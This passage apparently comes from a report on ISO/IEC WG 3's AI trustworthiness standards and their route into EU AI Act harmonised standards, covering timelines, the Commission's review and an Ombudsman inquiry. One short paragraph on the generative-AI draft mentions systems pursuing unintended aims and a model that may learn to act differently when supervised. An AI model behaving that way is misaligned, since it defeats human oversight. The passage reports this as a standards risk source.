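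ISO/IEC 23894 also has uses that the European draft excludes. A bank in Kenya, for example, might use it to manage the risk of losing money when its fraud detection model misses thefts. The bank may have no duties under the AI Act, and prEN 18228 is not meant for losses of this kind. A company selling in Europe could use both documents, ISO/IEC 23894 for its business risks and prEN 18228 for the safety of its product. The steps are similar enough that much of the same evidence can serve both. This fits Deussen's 2022 conjecture that risk management processes are comparable even where their scope and focus differ.

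### Risks of generative AI

WG 3 is now extending this approach to generative AI in TS 25568, the project that SC 42 voted in 2024 to put to a ballot. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) named Qing An of Alibaba as project leader. It argued that ISO/IEC 23894 has no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI, and that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for generative AI's particular risks. SC 42's members had until January 2025 to vote on the proposal. ISO/IEC (2026) opened the committee draft for study and ballot on 8 May 2026, and the original plan ran to January 2027.

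ISO's early draft *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* lists eight objectives and marks two as new. One is that content should be accurate. The other is that the knowledge a system generates should pose no catastrophic threat to people, society or the environment, for instance by making information on chemical or biological weapons easier to obtain. The draft is still based on ISO/IEC 23894, so risk still means an effect on objectives. But if an organisation adopts these objectives, harm to outsiders counts directly, even if nobody sues.

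The early draft also covers systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, a topic missing from TR 24028's headings on threats. It lists training on human feedback as a new source of risk, because a model might learn to behave differently when people supervise it.

Other passages are more debatable. The draft says that malicious users are difficult to manage at the model level and that platforms and service providers should handle them. Platforms can block accounts, but developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who downloads a model may not use a platform at all. The draft also calls for content that aligns with "mainstream social values", without specifying which society's. WG 3 has since had time to change these passages. It also had much to add, because the early draft's headings on risk treatment and controls shared a single page with most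 of the risk analysis.

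## How the group's work reaches EU harmonised standards

A WG 3 text has legal effect under the AI Act only as part of a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 23894 has no such effect by itself, even though CEN and CENELEC have adopted it as a European standard. Following an ISO/IEC standard therefore does not prove that a company complies with the Act. The first standard that the Commission cited for the Act, in October 2026, did not come from WG 3.

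### From request to presumption

The process begins with a standardisation request, in which the European Commission asks for standards on particular subjects. It made its first AI request in May 2023, before the Act was final. The current request is the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which repealed and replaced the 2023 decision, though people often call it an amendment. It covers the same ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking whether a system meets the requirements).

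The original deadline was April 2025, but the new one is unclear. The decision gives 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after its own date, while JTC 21's secretariat gave August 2026 in slides for national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The later date is more plausible because the Commission replaced the request partly to allow for "significant delays".

JTC 21 writes the drafts. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and explain the law, but do not draft. Each draft goes to a public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and send comments. The revised text then normally goes to a formal vote. After publication, the Commission assesses whether the standard covers the legal requirements properly. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

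Citation creates a presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the Act. If a high-risk system follows the cited standard, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's guide to the standards, the authorities would then have to prove that the system does not comply. The standard remains voluntary, and a provider may demonstrate compliance in another way.

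The presumption is also limited to what the standard covers. Each harmonised standard has an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to articles of the Act and must list any relevant requirements that the standard leaves out. For example, following EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, helps the maker of a hiring tool with Article 17, which requires a quality management system, but creates no presumption that the tool is accurate or that a human can oversee it. The European Parliament or a member state can also object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

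### Four routes into Europe

The Vienna Agreement links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement links IEC with CENELEC. Under these agreements, the European bodies can adopt an international standard unchanged or develop one jointly, with one side leading the work and both sides voting in parallel. A European standard can also cite an international one or use its vocabulary.

| Route | WG 3 documents | Legal effect |
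|---|---|---|
| Unchanged adoption | ISO/IEC 23894 | None unless the Commission cites it |
| Joint development | TS 12791, ISO/IEC 12792, ISO/IEC 25029, ISO/IEC 24029-3 | None unless the Commission cites it |
| Citation inside a European standard | None in the draft on logging | Depends on the European standard |
| Vocabulary and background | TR 24028, TR 24027, TR 24368, ISO/IEC 24029-1 | None |

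The last row lists technical reports, and adopting them in Europe would not add any requirements to them. WG 3's other documents, such as those on explainability, controllability and human oversight, can also inform European drafts without becoming part of them. For example, JTC 21 is writing its own draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, alongside ISO/IEC 42105.

Adoption by CEN and CENELEC has little legal effect in itself. For example, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that they put ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard from WG 1, out for enquiry in November 2025 with a view to adopting it directly. The Commission had already decided that the standard did not meet the Act's requirements on quality management.

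Joint development takes more work. SC 42 approved TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias, as a project in February 2022. It later extended the timetable to 36 months so that it could hold a second ballot on the draft with JTC 21. Filip reported in October 2024 that this ballot had passed by 28 votes to 1, with 11 abstentions. The proposal on generative AI also drew 11 abstentions, so this number may be routine and a poor guide to what countries thought of the text.

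In its present form, TS 12791 cannot provide a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because Article 40 applies only to harmonised standards. The Commission's request distinguishes these from other "standardisation deliverables", and a technical specification falls in the second group regardless of how many countries vote for it.

WG 3 balloted ISO/IEC 12792, on transparency, in parallel with CEN. ISO's online drafting system did not support parallel ballots, so the group had to take the project off the system. Administrative problems at the committee stage had already delayed the project by about two months. In October 2024, experts in Versailles were still working through comments on the enquiry draft, and the standard was published in 2025.

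The nudging project, ISO/IEC 25029, instead began in JTC 21 and became a joint project under ISO's lead in April 2024. Filip called the timeline "aggressive" and the comments from the proposal ballot "challenging". Staff had to transfer the text between the two drafting systems by hand, and JTC 21 supplied the wrong information about the editor. WG 3 removed self-assessment and third-party audits from the scope because ISO expects standards to stay neutral about who checks compliance. SC 42's members approved a committee draft, with comments, in late 2025. Nudging is not one of the ten areas in the Commission's request, so the project does not lead directly to a harmonised standard.

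Part 3 of the robustness series, on statistical methods, is also a joint project led by ISO/IEC. It is more relevant to the request, which includes robustness.

Citation appears to have brought little of WG 3's work into the harmonised standards so far. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft on logging that went to enquiry in May 2026, cites three other documents as part of its requirements: EN 18286, the risk management draft prEN 18228 and ISO/IEC 24970. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging, but it is not on WG 3's project list from 2024. Citing a document would also have limited effect, because under the request a clause that only points to another standard cannot be claimed to cover the legal requirements that standard addresses.

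WG 3's influence on vocabulary is also hard to find in this draft, since none of the definitions comes from a WG 3 document. The draft has "trustworthiness" in its title but does not define the word. It takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act, its definition of harm from prEN 18228, and others from older ISO/IEC standards on computing and security.

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, looks closer to the group's work. ETUC's description refers to bias "unwanted" by the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), which echoes the wording of TR 24027 and TS 12791. The Commission encourages such borrowing, but only where the international term fits the Act. If a definition differs from the one in the Act, the standard has to state the difference, and the Act's definition prevails.

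### What the Commission found lacking

In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the European Commission's digital department and its science service, the Joint Research Centre, reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the AI Act. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that the officials had found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

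The officials used a checklist that CEN, CENELEC and the Commission had agreed on for assessing standards. It says that requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests should be reproducible. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the manufacturer's competence or resources.

ISO/IEC 42001 failed for a more basic reason. The Commission found "foundational differences" between that standard and the Act in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the European alternative, Adam Leon Smith adds that a harmonised standard may not let a provider pick from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Smith, who edits WG 3's work on bias, notes that the enquiry draft of EN 18286 has an annex to help companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001.

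The same objection should apply to ISO/IEC 23894, because the request uses the product-safety definition of risk. Under the request, JTC 21 can base a harmonised standard on an ISO or IEC text only if the text is compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions. ISO/IEC 23894 is also guidance, so an authority would have nothing to check even if the standard defined risk better.

Filip had seen part of this problem before the review. The October 2024 report listed the "need of verifiable requirements standards suitable to be harmonized with regulations" among its key issues and linked it to WG 3's relationship with JTC 21. Of the group's ten publications at that point, five were technical reports and two more had "guidance" in their titles, so at most three could have offered the kind of requirement that the Commission wanted.

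TS 12791 partly filled the gap, but it lets each organisation set its own limits for bias, which is hard to reconcile with a checklist that rules out arbitrary choices. A stricter text might have suited the Commission better but might also have been harder to agree internationally. WG 3 was comparing its work with American and Singaporean frameworks as well as with the AI Act, and a limit written for European law might not suit countries outside the EU.

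Writing the standards in Europe has not solved the problem. The February 2025 review covered JTC 21's own drafts, and some needed a lot more work. Later that year, the Commission identified so many improvements to the cybersecurity draft that a comprehensive rewrite began.

### The position in late 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until standards and other support were ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring. They apply from August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

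CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that EN 18286, the quality management standard, had been published as the first standard to support the EU AI Act. The Commission cited it in October, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). JTC 21 was still developing the other standards in July, when Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed the committee's major projects in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

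| Area in the request | Main project | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited, October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | At enquiry, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | At enquiry, May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Datasets, including bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
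| Accuracy | prEN 18281 (computer vision) and ISO/IEC 23282 (language) | In development, July 2026 |
| Robustness | ISO/IEC 24029-3 (neural networks only) | Enquiry vote closed, April 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

Accuracy and robustness have the least certain place in this programme. In December 2025, prEN 18229-2 was the draft on accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By July 2026, JTC 21 had split those three subjects into separate parts, and prEN 18229-2 had become the draft on transparency. Older articles that cite prEN 18229-2 may be referring to the accuracy and robustness draft.

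Luxembourg's list of major standards includes no general project on accuracy and robustness. One may exist, since the list covers only 17 of JTC 21's 35 projects, but it would be a strange omission. The narrower projects in the table cover parts of the subject. If no broader project appears, WG 3's robustness series could matter more in Europe, although it covers only neural networks, which are one kind of AI.

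The timetable is tight even with the later application dates. EN 18286 went to enquiry on 30 October 2025 and became applicable just under a year later. At the same pace, the logging draft would become applicable in May 2027, less than seven months before the rules apply to hiring tools. CEN's catalogue lists a more cautious schedule, with publication planned for 30 May 2027 and citation still to follow. Both dates fall after the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it again.

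The Commission told the Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime. Under Article 41 it could also write its own "common specifications" in place of inadequate standards, but it had no plans to do so.

### The October 2025 fast track

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards tried to speed up the work. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if its enquiry was positive. In that case, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start immediately after publication.

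*Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Critics objected to both the smaller drafting group and the shorter procedure. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects closest to WG 3's work.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defended the package as exceptional and temporary. The small group would send each draft to the full working group for final comments, and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. The boards had also consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests.

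This defence is more convincing for the drafting group than for skipping the final vote. Somebody has to turn comments into a coherent text, and JTC 21's secretariat had said that many of its experts were new to drafting standards. Countries also vote at the enquiry stage, but a country that supports a draft while asking for an important correction may see the draft published without it, and companies could then rely on the uncorrected text until the next version. WG 3 had extended the timetable for TS 12791 to allow a second ballot, while JTC 21's own draft on bias could now lose its final ballot.

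EN 18286 does not seem to have skipped the formal vote. Its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows a vote that closed on 11 June 2026. It will matter more whether JTC 21 skips the vote on drafts that attracted more disagreement.

### Corporate weight and the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the European Commission to publish the minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and to make consultants name their clients. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September with *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

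The Commission answered that a survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also argued that the work needs people from industry, who understand the technology and will use the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

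The survey weakens the claim that large companies dominate by numbers. It does not show who writes most of the text or who pays the "independents", and outsiders cannot easily check. JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so Filip would be listed under NSAI and not under Huawei, which has employed Filip since January 2021 according to the conference biography.

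The complaint proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that those rules require experts to have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That objection is a good argument against banning such experts, but not against naming their employers. The Commission said only that somebody would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

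In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, since a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On that reasoning, the ruling now covers EN 18286. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho replied in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers documents from the drafting process.

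Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the Ombudsman's record of the Commission's reply (European Commission, 2026). She nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more open, as the European Ombudsman announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).
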